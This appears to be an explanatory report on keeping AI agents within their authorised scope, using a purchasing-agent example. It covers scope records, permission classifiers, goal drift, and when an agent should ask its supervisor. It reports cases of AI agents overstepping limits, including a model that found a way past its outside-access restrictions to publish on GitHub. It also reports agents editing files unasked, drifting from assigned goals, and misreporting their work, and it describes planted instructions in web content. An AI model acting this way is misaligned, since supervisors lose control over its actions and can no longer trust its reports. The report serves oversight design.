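Handovers need their own check because the receiving agent can mistake an unapproved instruction for an approved one. Anthropic notes that when one agent delegates to another, the second receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it. If the purchasing agent tells a second agent to sign with B, the second can't see that the manager never approved B. The first agent should pass on the scope record with the task.

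### What caused the change

A mismatch shows that the manager has something to decide or correct. The cause affects what she needs to know.

With **changed circumstances**, the record was correct when it was made but is now out of date. A's withdrawal is an example, and the agent should be able to show evidence of it, such as A's email. With **conflicting goals**, two valid instructions can't both be followed, and a person has to rank them. For example, the finance department might freeze new spending on Wednesday while the manager's Friday deadline still applies.

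With a **misread instruction**, the manager's goal hasn't changed. The agent had it wrong from the start. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of them. In 44.10% of those misreadings, the developer had left an important detail out of the request, as when one asked for "pagination" and got endless scrolling instead of numbered pages. A scope record helps with such mistakes only if it keeps the manager's own words or the manager checks the agent's version.

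**Excess initiative** means the agent understands the goal but does more than the person authorised. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. Questions also trigger excess initiative. In a second test by Lim and Neo, the simulated user only asked how or why something worked, but the agents edited files in 6 to 31 of 100 sessions, with Kimi K3 having the highest rate. Some of these edits were fairly harmless because they affected only comments or documentation. The same behaviour would be serious in a purchasing agent, which might place an order when the manager only asks, "Could B do this for less?"

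The software a model runs in can greatly affect how often it takes excess initiative. When Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four coding products, its rate of overeager actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. OpenHands, the one designed to ask before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5% across the models tested in it, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products.

**Planted instructions** come from material the agent reads. For example, B could write on its website that purchasing agents should treat its product as an approved replacement. The agent can use facts from such material but shouldn't treat it as authorization, even when the author has no bad intentions.

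OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an innocent example. An internal model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the workplace messaging service Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask participants to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

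The model never asked a person to resolve the conflict. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step, and OpenAI says that they would stop and return to the user when they met such restrictions. People learned of the problem because those models got stuck. The newer model's greater persistence removed this unplanned safeguard. A scope record with the entry "publish only on Slack" would have exposed the mismatch as soon as the model planned to post on GitHub. The model could then have asked before looking for a way around the restriction.

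Anthropic also lists the possibility that a model pursues its own goal, but says it did not see this in practice.

### Experiments on gradual drift

**Gradual drift** is the hardest cause to notice because no single event marks the change. In an early experiment, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The available shares fell into two groups, each suited to one goal. During the simulation, the model received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no direct order to switch.

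The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If φ is the fraction of the available budget that the model invested in line with its assigned goal, then

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(pressured run),

with negative values counted as zero. A fall from 80% to 60% therefore gives a score of 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 randomised versions of the simulation.

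When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the researchers added that the stated goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other. A scope record can reduce drift in the same way, by stating which goal takes priority.

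In another version, the models' instructions were to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. Even after 64 steps, it drifted only slightly, by keeping shares it should have sold. The other models were also more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by placing new orders with the right supplier but never cancelling the standing order with the old one.

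To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was much lower, so length alone explained little. When they instead filled the phase with examples of the model giving meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that interpretation were not statistically significant.

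Newer models do better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. In a harder version, where the agent also had to switch goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old shares.

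Menon and colleagues also rewrote the assigned goal partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A manager who changes her instruction can't assume that the agent has changed course, so she needs to see its next plan compared with the new record. These results may not transfer well to other work, since preliminary tests in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of taking over from a weaker agent depends heavily on the setting.

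Drift can also come from a conflict between an instruction and values that a model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule to follow through 12 programming tasks, with ten runs per experiment. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. In one experiment, the rule was to favour speed by reusing an earlier authentication check, and the comments gave reasons to check again. GPT-5 mini broke this rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It drifted little when the rule was to favour security and the comments gave reasons to favour speed.

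An agent that objects to the rule should tell the person who wrote it, even if its drift towards better security is understandable. Otherwise, that person would still believe that the program reused the earlier check, and might plan around its speed. The experiment also shows that anyone who can edit the code may be able to influence the agent, even without authority over its work.

All these experiments forced a choice between two opposed options under unusually persistent pressure, and they used older models than Lim and Neo did. The rates are therefore poor predictions for a current office agent. Designers can learn more from how the models failed, particularly their tendency to inherit drift and to leave old commitments in place.

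### The permission classifier

Anthropic built an outside check for Claude Code partly because users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. The check is a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip the check. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the action the agent is about to take. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action. It also withholds the material the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions.

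The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real cases of excess initiative. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions, or about 40, but missed 17% of the real cases.

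That 17% is about nine cases, and with a sample of 52 the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The rate may also differ for vaguer requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an independent test around 128 prompts in which the user's intent is clear but the target, reach or risk of the action is not.

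In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated a related approval as consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

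People make the same mistake with ordinary purchases. Suppose the agent sends the manager B's quotation and she replies "Looks good, thanks." She may have approved only the agent's research, and she hasn't mentioned signing or the two-year term. A checker should ask whether she explicitly approved this action, this target and this consequence. If any of them is missing, the action is still unapproved.

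Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. According to Hyrax, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison, while human testers stopped 143. These are Anthropic's own measurements, but the gap is so large that manually reviewing every command looks like a poor alternative. By November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

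### Self-report and outside checks

An outside check can't replace the agent's own report. Anthropic's classifier wouldn't be given the email in which A withdraws the product, so a similar checker could block the contract with B but couldn't alert the manager that the renewal had become impossible. The checker would also miss failures to act, such as when models kept the wrong shares in the trading simulation, because it only examines actions the agent attempts.

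There is some evidence that agents can report their goals accurately. Arike and colleagues asked each model at the end of a run what goal it was following, and the answers closely matched the measured drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini usually did. But several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested could identify the right goal and still fail to pursue it, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent is pursuing that goal.

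Reports of finished work are also unreliable. Tang and colleagues found that in 22.58% of the episodes where developers objected, the agent had misreported its work, for instance by declaring success too early. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of problems fell. The study could count only the false reports that developers noticed and challenged in the conversation, so it can't show how many others they believed.

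A checker that examines one action at a time can also miss a series of acceptable steps that leads to an unacceptable result. After the GitHub incident and others like it, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low severity. This is only a rough test, because a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original behaviour.

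For the purchasing agent, it makes sense to have the agent report what it has learned, with A's email attached, while a separate program compares the supplier, price and term in the draft contract with the scope record. If the agent reports a routine renewal but the program finds B's name on the contract, the manager should see both findings. Neither check will help if the scope record itself is wrong. For example, if the company decided last spring to stop using the software and the manager forgot, the agent could renew with A at the right price before Friday and pass every comparison.

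## Choosing between acting, notifying, asking and stopping

When a plan doesn't match the scope record, as with buying B's two-year substitute, the purchasing agent still has to choose whether to act, notify the manager, ask her or stop. AI developers have written rules for this choice that favour asking. But every question takes the manager's time, so she also needs a way to work out which questions are worth asking.

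### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, requires an agent and its user to share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects it may cause and when it must pause for approval. A product's settings can establish the scope, for example with an option to apply code changes automatically, so users don't have to negotiate it every time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added the section on scope of autonomy and another on side effects in September 2025. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to either section.

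Under OpenAI's rule, an agent should notify the user and seek approval if it can't complete the task within its scope, or if a broader scope would substantially improve the results. It must stay within the scope until the user or developer who set it agrees to widen it, even when going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. The purchasing agent therefore may not sign with B without approval, however good the offer. The clause about better results also covers a case that joint intention theory leaves out, in which A still sells the product but B would do the job for €15,000 less.

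OpenAI wants its models to think about what users are trying to achieve in the long run, but tells them never to pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. In its example, a user is having trouble with a colleague. The model can suggest ways to approach the colleague, but must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

Like the scope record, OpenAI's version has named fields, including the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Asking the user to confirm a scope at the start can replace several later questions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the reservations,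 neither of which the user had mentioned.

According to the section on side effects, the agent can also avoid questions by choosing actions it can undo. When a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI prefers that the model offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any that matter. The purchasing agent could similarly ask B to keep its quotation open for a week, if doing so didn't commit the company to anything.

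Agents also have to deal with details that nobody specified. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects a model to fill these in on its own while carefully controlling side effects. Anthropic's permission classifier treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, but the two approaches probably differ less in practice than they seem to. OpenAI allows reasonable assumptions if they would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoid significant risks that nobody approved. An agent could assume that the manager wants the invoice sent to the usual address, but not that she wants a two-year commitment, because she could plausibly object strongly to that.

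Instructions from different people can also conflict. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users', and a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level. Text that an agent reads through its tools has no authority by default, so if the finance department emails a spending freeze, the purchasing agent should ask the manager whether to follow it. OpenAI tells its models to lean towards asking before any potentially costly action if an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, the user may have made a mistake, or the source of an instruction is unclear.

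Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* (2026) has a similar purpose to the *Model Spec*. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and tries to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" that people normally apply to humans. OpenAI's passage on scope is closer to a software specification, with fields that a program can enforce.

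Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This should help with the two-year term, which the manager never mentioned. A's withdrawal differs because the manager's instruction was clear and the facts changed. Anyone testing an agent should include both kinds of problem.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the *Model Spec*. A company should treat the published rules as a statement of the developer's aims until it has tested the agent on its own kind of work.

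### What a question is worth

OpenAI's rule requires the agent to ask before it leaves its scope, but somebody still has to decide how wide the scope should be. The manager could let the agent make certain changes and report them afterwards. To decide which ones, she needs to weigh the delay and interruption a question causes against the losses it prevents.

This way of thinking has a long history in research on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, cite a 1999 paper by Horvitz that advocates using decision theory to choose between acting and engaging the user. Decision theory compares options by multiplying each possible loss by its probability. A simple version for changes of goal needs four quantities:

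- *p* is the chance that the supervisor would endorse the change.
- *L* is the loss if an unwanted change goes ahead.
- *q* is the chance that the reviewer spots an unwanted change when the agent asks about it.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the interruption, the time it takes to answer and any delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks, it incurs *c*, and an unwanted change still gets through whenever the reviewer misses it. The expected loss is then *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking is cheaper when

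(1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose it would cost €12,000 to get out of B's contract early. The agent is 90% sure that the manager would accept B, and she spots 70% of unwanted changes. Asking takes half an hour of her time, which costs €60 at €120 an hour. It saves 0.1 × 0.7 × €12,000 = €840 on average, so the agent should ask. Changing one number at a time, asking would still be worthwhile if the manager spotted more than 5% of unwanted changes, or if the agent were less than 99.3% sure of her approval.

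Now suppose she wants a particular brand of printer toner that has sold out, and a compatible cartridge costs the same. The agent is 95% sure that she would accept the cartridge, but buying it would waste €50 if she didn't. Asking first would save 0.05 × 0.7 × €50 = €1.75 on average, which is less than the value of a minute of her time. The agent should order the cartridge and notify her if she has already allowed it to make small substitutions like this. Without that permission, the purchase would be out of scope and the agent shouldn't use the calculation to justify it, although the calculation does give her a reason to grant permission in advance.

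In Tambe's STEAM, a simulated pilot weighs the drawbacks of sending a message against the harm that could follow if a teammate doesn't know the news, allowing for the chance that the teammate already knows. By that reasoning, the agent should nearly always report a change of goal. A line about the toner takes a few seconds to read, and the manager may still be able to return the cartridge. Her reaction also helps the agent estimate *p* more accurately for the next substitution. However, STEAM's calculation covers only whether to tell someone. It doesn't include the chance that the person would refuse, so it can't show that a notice is enough.

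The formula for asking makes two generous assumptions about the reviewer, namely that she never refuses a good change and that a refusal costs nothing beyond *c*. Real reviewers sometimes say no because they are busy or have misunderstood. If she refuses a good change with probability *r*, and each such refusal loses a benefit worth *G*, the agent should ask only when

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* − *p* × *r* × *G* > *c*.

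Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good changes and each refusal costs the company €4,000. This reduces the expected saving from asking by 0.9 × 0.05 × €4,000 = €180. For the contract with B, asking still saves €660 and is clearly worthwhile. If leaving the contract cost only €3,000, the saving would fall from €210 to €30, less than the €60 cost of asking. So a reviewer who wrongly refuses good changes can make it counterproductive to ask about moderate losses, even if asking her about large ones is useful.

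The formula also treats each question as separate, but a manager who has already answered thirty questions today may read the next one less carefully, which lowers *q*. An average can also mislead when *L* is large enough to ruin the company, since few owners would accept a small chance of bankruptcy in return for fewer interruptions. Asking is useful even if the manager approves everything, because she learns that the company is committing itself to B and has a chance to object. If *q* is close to zero, the company should improve the review or keep the agent away from such decisions, rather than let it sign without asking.

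### When stopping is cheaper

Asking about B is risky because, once the agent has prepared the contract, a careless yes is enough to commit the company. If the agent instead stops and gives the task back, the manager has to decide what to buy and arrange it herself. This takes more of her time, but it leaves no prepared contract that she could approve carelessly.

Suppose stopping costs €1,000 in extra work and a short gap in support, whether or not the manager would have accepted B. The table compares the expected costs when the agent has good reason to think she would accept B and when it has found emails suggesting that the company may abandon the software.

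| | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign with B | €1,200 | €7,200 |
| Ask, with B's contract ready to sign | €420 | €2,220 |
| Stop and hand the task back | €1,000 | €1,000 |

Asking costs the least when she will probably accept B. When she probably won't, stopping costs less than half as much as asking, because she misses 30% of unwanted changes and those misses are expensive. The cheaper option changes at a *p* of about 0.74. The agent could get some of the benefit of stopping by telling her that A has withdrawn without preparing B's contract. This would leave the question open and make her less likely to approve B by accident.

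Stopping is also better when nobody with authority can answer before the deadline and the agent would otherwise have to sign without permission. It is also better when the agent has reason to distrust its own understanding. For example, if the agent discovers that a page on B's website was written to manipulate purchasing agents, a request based on that page might pass the manipulation on to the manager.

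Stopping abruptly can itself do harm. If the agent has already cancelled the old arrangement with A and stops before replacing it, the company is worse off than if the agent had never started. OpenAI tells its models to prepare for sudden interruptions before they take irreversible steps, for example by backing up the current state, trying a dry run, and documenting what they have done and how to reverse it. This limits the harm from stopping, so it remains a realistic option later in the task.

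### How far to trust the agent's own estimate

The manager can find *L* in the contract and estimate *c* from her salary and the delay. The agent is the obvious source for *p*, but its estimate is often least reliable when it matters most, because the misunderstanding that makes a question necessary can also make the agent think the question is unnecessary. If it has accepted the reseller's description of B's product as the "successor" to A's, it will think this is a routine renewal and be nearly certain that she will approve.

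When the possible loss is large, deciding whether to ask also requires a more precise estimate of approval than anyone is likely to have. In the first worked case, the agent could skip the question only if it were more than 99.3% sure of approval. To check that figure with 95% confidence, the manager would have to endorse about 420 similar changes in a row. Few managers will make that many comparable decisions, and an agent that reports 99.5% certainty without such a record is guessing.

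Some evidence suggests that models ask more when they should. In 500,000 interactive sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may have affected the result. The finding is encouraging but is weak evidence about *p*, because an agent that asked random questions whenever a task looked difficult would produce the same pattern even if it couldn't predict which changes its user would reject.

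Anthropic also looked at why work stopped, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point at which the agent stops. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
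| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change requirements during the task | 5% |

Most of these stops seem to concern the plan or the information needed for it. Choosing between approaches, for instance, usually doesn't change the goal. An impossible or outdated goal is not among the common reasons, although the broader categories may include such cases. Changes of requirements account for only 5% of the interruptions, and in those cases the user noticed that the goal had changed. The 32% who supplied context or corrections may interest a designer more, because some of them gave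 the agent information it could have asked for.

Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into categories, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. The data come from one company's coding product in late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. The data may be a poor guide to purchasing, where running a test usually won't reveal a mistake.

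The same study shows that users move away from approving each action as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent by watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable reading for software, though the higher interruption rate may also come from harder tasks. Supervision by watching is less reassuring for a contract, because the manager would have to be watching at the right moment to interrupt before the agent signs.

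A record of the supervisor's decisions is a better source for *p*. If the manager has approved 58 of the last 60 substitutions of office supplies, the company can use that rate as *p* for office supplies. The rate is almost no help in predicting decisions about two-year software contracts, so the agent should keep asking about those.

### Fixed triggers

Many designers avoid estimating probabilities for each decision and give the agent a list of conditions that always lead to a request. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a protocol for contacting people that uses three:

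- **Low confidence.** The probability that the agent assigns to its next planned action falls below a set threshold.
- **Irreversibility.** The next action has effects that the agent can't undo, such as transferring funds or deleting a database.
- **Exhausted budget.** The agent goes round in a loop or reaches its maximum number of reasoning steps without finishing.

When a condition applies, the agent chooses one of four types of message. A request for permission stops the agent completely until a person allows or denies the action. A request for clarification or for missing information pauses only the work that depends on the answer, and a notification doesn't pause anything.

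Liang and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a simulated agent that repairs a shop's checkout service. The agent has a fix for a memory leak but finds two configuration files, one for the live service and one for a trial version. Its confidence in either choice is below the threshold of 0.8, so it asks an engineer, who picks the live one. The agent then asks his permission to restart the service, because the protocol lists restarts as critical actions. The example clearly shows how the parts fit together, but a single invented scenario can't establish how often the triggers would catch real mistakes or interrupt people unnecessarily.

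The irreversibility trigger seems the soundest of the three, because it stands in for a large *L* and works even when the agent is confidently wrong. It may also cause few interruptions. In a sample of 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions would have to ask about two of them. But nearly half the sample came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. An office agent that sends emails all day would set off this trigger much more often, and most of those emails would be harmless.

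Low confidence has the weakness already described as a trigger. The protocol's version also measures how likely the agent is to choose an action, while the supervisor cares about how likely she is to endorse the result. An agent can be unsure which of two equally acceptable suppliers to choose, or quite sure of an unacceptable one. The budget trigger has no counterpart in the formula, but it helps catch an agent that is stuck. A time limit on each obstacle might have stopped OpenAI's internal model during the hour it spent looking for a way past the restrictions on outside access.

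All three triggers can miss a change of goal. Suppose the purchasing agent gives up on A and spends the week negotiating with B by email. It is confident, it hasn't committed the company to anything, and it has plenty of steps left. The protocol wouldn't make it ask until it was about to sign, when it would be too late for the manager to telephone A and get an exception. Designers should therefore make a failed comparison with the scope record a separate trigger, however confident the agent is.

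They can also use the formula to set the triggers in advance. If the manager endorses about 95% of substitutions and spots 70% of the bad ones, and each question costs €60, asking is worth the money when the possible loss exceeds €60 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7), or about €1,700. If she endorses only 90%, the limit falls to about €860. She can round that limit down to €500 and put it in the scope record, where ordinary software can enforce it. A fixed limit will be wrong in some cases, but she can understand it and the agent can't argue its way around it.

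### One supervisor and several agents

If the manager runs five agents instead of one, a question from one of them can delay her answers to the others, so *c* depends on what else is waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang study this problem with a mathematical model in which each agent handles one purchase and is missing one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The agent may find the requirement in old orders, or it can ask the manager, who is available only some of the time and can answer only one question at a time.

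The model separates costs that *c* lumps together. An agent pays a fee for interrupting her with a question, another for the time she takes to answer, and a charge for every period in which its task remains unfinished. Searching the records has a cost as well. Suppose the answer is in the records with probability *r*, and each search finds it with probability *f* if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

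*r* × *f* × (1 − *f*)ᵏ ÷ (1 − *r* + *r* × (1 − *f*)ᵏ).

With *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.5, that chance starts at 30% and falls to 14% after two failures and 2% after five, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer was never there.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other tasks needs only two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. The first determines when it should ask the manager, and the second determines when it should stop searching while it waits for her to become available. A successful search before the agent asks avoids interrupting her. After it asks, she has already been interrupted, so a successful search saves only her answering time and the rest of the wait.

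Their example assigns a penalty of 1 unit to an answer, 1 to each period of delay and 0.1 to each search. The manager is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. A successful search after asking therefore saves 3 units. After four failed searches, the expected saving from another is about 0.13, which is more than the 0.1 penalty, but after five it is only 0.07. The waiting agent should then stop searching, regardless of the penalty it has already incurred for interrupting the manager.

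The threshold for asking does depend on the penalty for interrupting the manager. If the penalty is 1.5 units or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At 3 units it should ask after one failure, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. This threshold can be higher or lower than the number of failures after which an agent already waiting for a reply would stop searching. At 60 units it is higher, because a successful search would still spare the manager the interruption.

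Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking its question sooner, because it can get on with that work while the manager answers. A search would take time away from the other work. In one example, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, and the policy still has the lowest cost of any available. Letting agents withdraw questions can have a similar effect. In a related example, it reduces the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 while again raising the chance of an answer from 50% to 75%.

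Companies should be careful about treating a low number of questions as a sign of a good agent, because an agent can also ask less by making more assumptions. They need to check the results to tell the difference. In Anthropic's own Claude Code sessions, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so the drop may well have been progress in that case.

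With several agents, the manager can't simply give each question a score and answer the highest first. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If those are the only two tasks, she should answer A first. In Wang and colleagues' example, that order gives a loss of 6.100 units, and the reverse gives 6.135. If a third task, C, is added that only she can resolve, and A and B stay the same, answering B first gives the lower loss, 7.360 against 7.650. This is because the agent working on A will probably find the answer itself in the meantime, which leaves her free for C.

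Finding the best order for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing the manager, then add up the results. Across 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. In a test with language-model agents doing procurement tasks, it had the lowest average cost in every setting.

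These results assume that the designer knows how likely a search is to succeed and that every answer from the manager is correct. This makes her a perfect reviewer in the earlier formula, so the model doesn't cover what happens when too many questions make her careless. It also deals only with missing information, while a change of goal often involves missing permission as well. The purchasing agent might learn from old emails that A sometimes keeps existing customers on, but it won't find permission to sign with B there unless someone with authority gave it earlier. When a search can't succeed, the agent gains nothing by delaying the question. It should tell the manager about A's withdrawal straight away and compare suppliers while it waits.

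## Writing and presenting the request

Suppose it is Wednesday morning and the purchasing agent needs the manager's decision about B's two-year contract. It could send her this message:

> The support renewal hit a problem, but I've found a suitable alternative within budget. Shall I continue?

Nothing in the message is false. B's product may well be suitable, and €38,000 is under the ceiling. But "continue" implies that the manager would be extending something she has already approved, when she would be accepting a new supplier for two years. If she answers yes, neither the agent nor an auditor can tell what she agreed to.

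### What the message must contain

A request to change a goal should contain eight things:

1. The approved goal, in the supervisor's own words. She may have given the instruction weeks ago, and her own wording lets her notice if the agent misread it.
2. The proposed goal, with every difference from the approved one. She may miss any difference that she has to find for herself.
3. What changed. If a supplier has withdrawn, she needs another way to get support. If the agent misunderstood her, she only needs to correct it.
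4. The evidence, copied from its source, so that she can check the facts without relying on the agent's interpretation.
5. The options, including doing nothing. A yes-or-no question about B hides the possibility of asking A for an exception.
6. What she can undo later, and at what cost. This tells her how carefully to read the rest.
7. The deadline and the reason for it. She can then decide when to deal with the request, and she can challenge a deadline that a supplier has invented to hurry her.
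8. What happens if nobody answers. Otherwise she may assume that the agent will wait when it won't, or the reverse.

Airline crews have a similar routine, which Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe as "verbalize, verify, monitor" in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. A pilot states an intended action before taking it, a colleague checks that it fits the crew's current goal, and both then watch the result. The check works because the colleague knows the current goal, but a manager reading her phone between meetings may not remember what she asked for. The message should therefore put the old and new goals close together.

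Shively and colleagues also say that when automation proposes a course of action, it should give its reasoning, the predicted outcomes and the other options it considered. They suggest letting the pilot enter a different option for the automation to evaluate in the same way. The manager could use this too, for example to check whether three months of emergency support would be enough.

Here is a fuller version of the agent's request:

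> **Subject: Decision needed by Friday 15:00: A has withdrawn the product we were renewing**
>
> You asked me to "renew the support contract with A for at most €40,000 by Friday". I can't do this because A withdrew the product on Monday. A's email is attached, and its sales page still showed the product as withdrawn at 9:00 today. I'd like your permission to buy from B instead, which would mean a different supplier, a different product and a two-year commitment, none of which you have approved. B would charge €38,000 in total, and leaving early would cost €12,000 under the clause copied below. This option assumes that B covers our two older servers, which I haven't confirmed. You could also ask A for an exception. I wrote to its sales desk this morning and have had no reply, but you may know someone better placed to help. If you do neither, support ends on Friday at midnight. The software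 will keep working, but nobody will fix faults. B's offer closes on Friday at 17:00, and the paperwork takes two hours. I haven't signed or cancelled anything. If you don't answer, I won't sign, and support will end.

The subject line replaces "hit a problem", which could mean a broken web page or a lawsuit. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, suggests that people could decide when to deal with an interruption if they knew its source, urgency and nature, how long they had and how long it would take. The manager can get most of this from the subject line. The agent could add an estimate of how long the request will take her, such as "about half an hour".

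"Within budget" is the most misleading phrase in the short message. It draws attention to a check that B's offer passed and leaves out the ones it failed, which were the agent's reason for asking. "Suitable alternative" gives the agent's conclusion instead of the facts the manager needs to reach her own. The full message lists the three differences and makes clear that she hasn't approved any of them.

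The third option gives her something to compare B with. Without it, she might approve B in a hurry because she thinks the software will stop working on Friday. Many companies could manage for a week without support, and some managers would prefer that to a two-year commitment.

The sentence about the older servers may be the most useful in the message, because it shows her where to look. She might know that the company is about to retire those servers, or that they run the payroll. The agent should include only the doubts that could change her decision, along with any assumptions it has made in the meantime.

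The full message takes her about a minute to read. That is €2 of her time, which is trivial for a €38,000 contract. For the substitute toner cartridge, one line is enough: "Your usual toner was sold out, so I ordered a compatible one at the same price. You can return it until the 14th."

### Does more explanation lead to better decisions?

Researchers have tested this under the name of agent transparency, which refers to how well an interface helps a person understand a system's intentions, reasoning and plans. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide the information into three levels:

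- Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers its predictions, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

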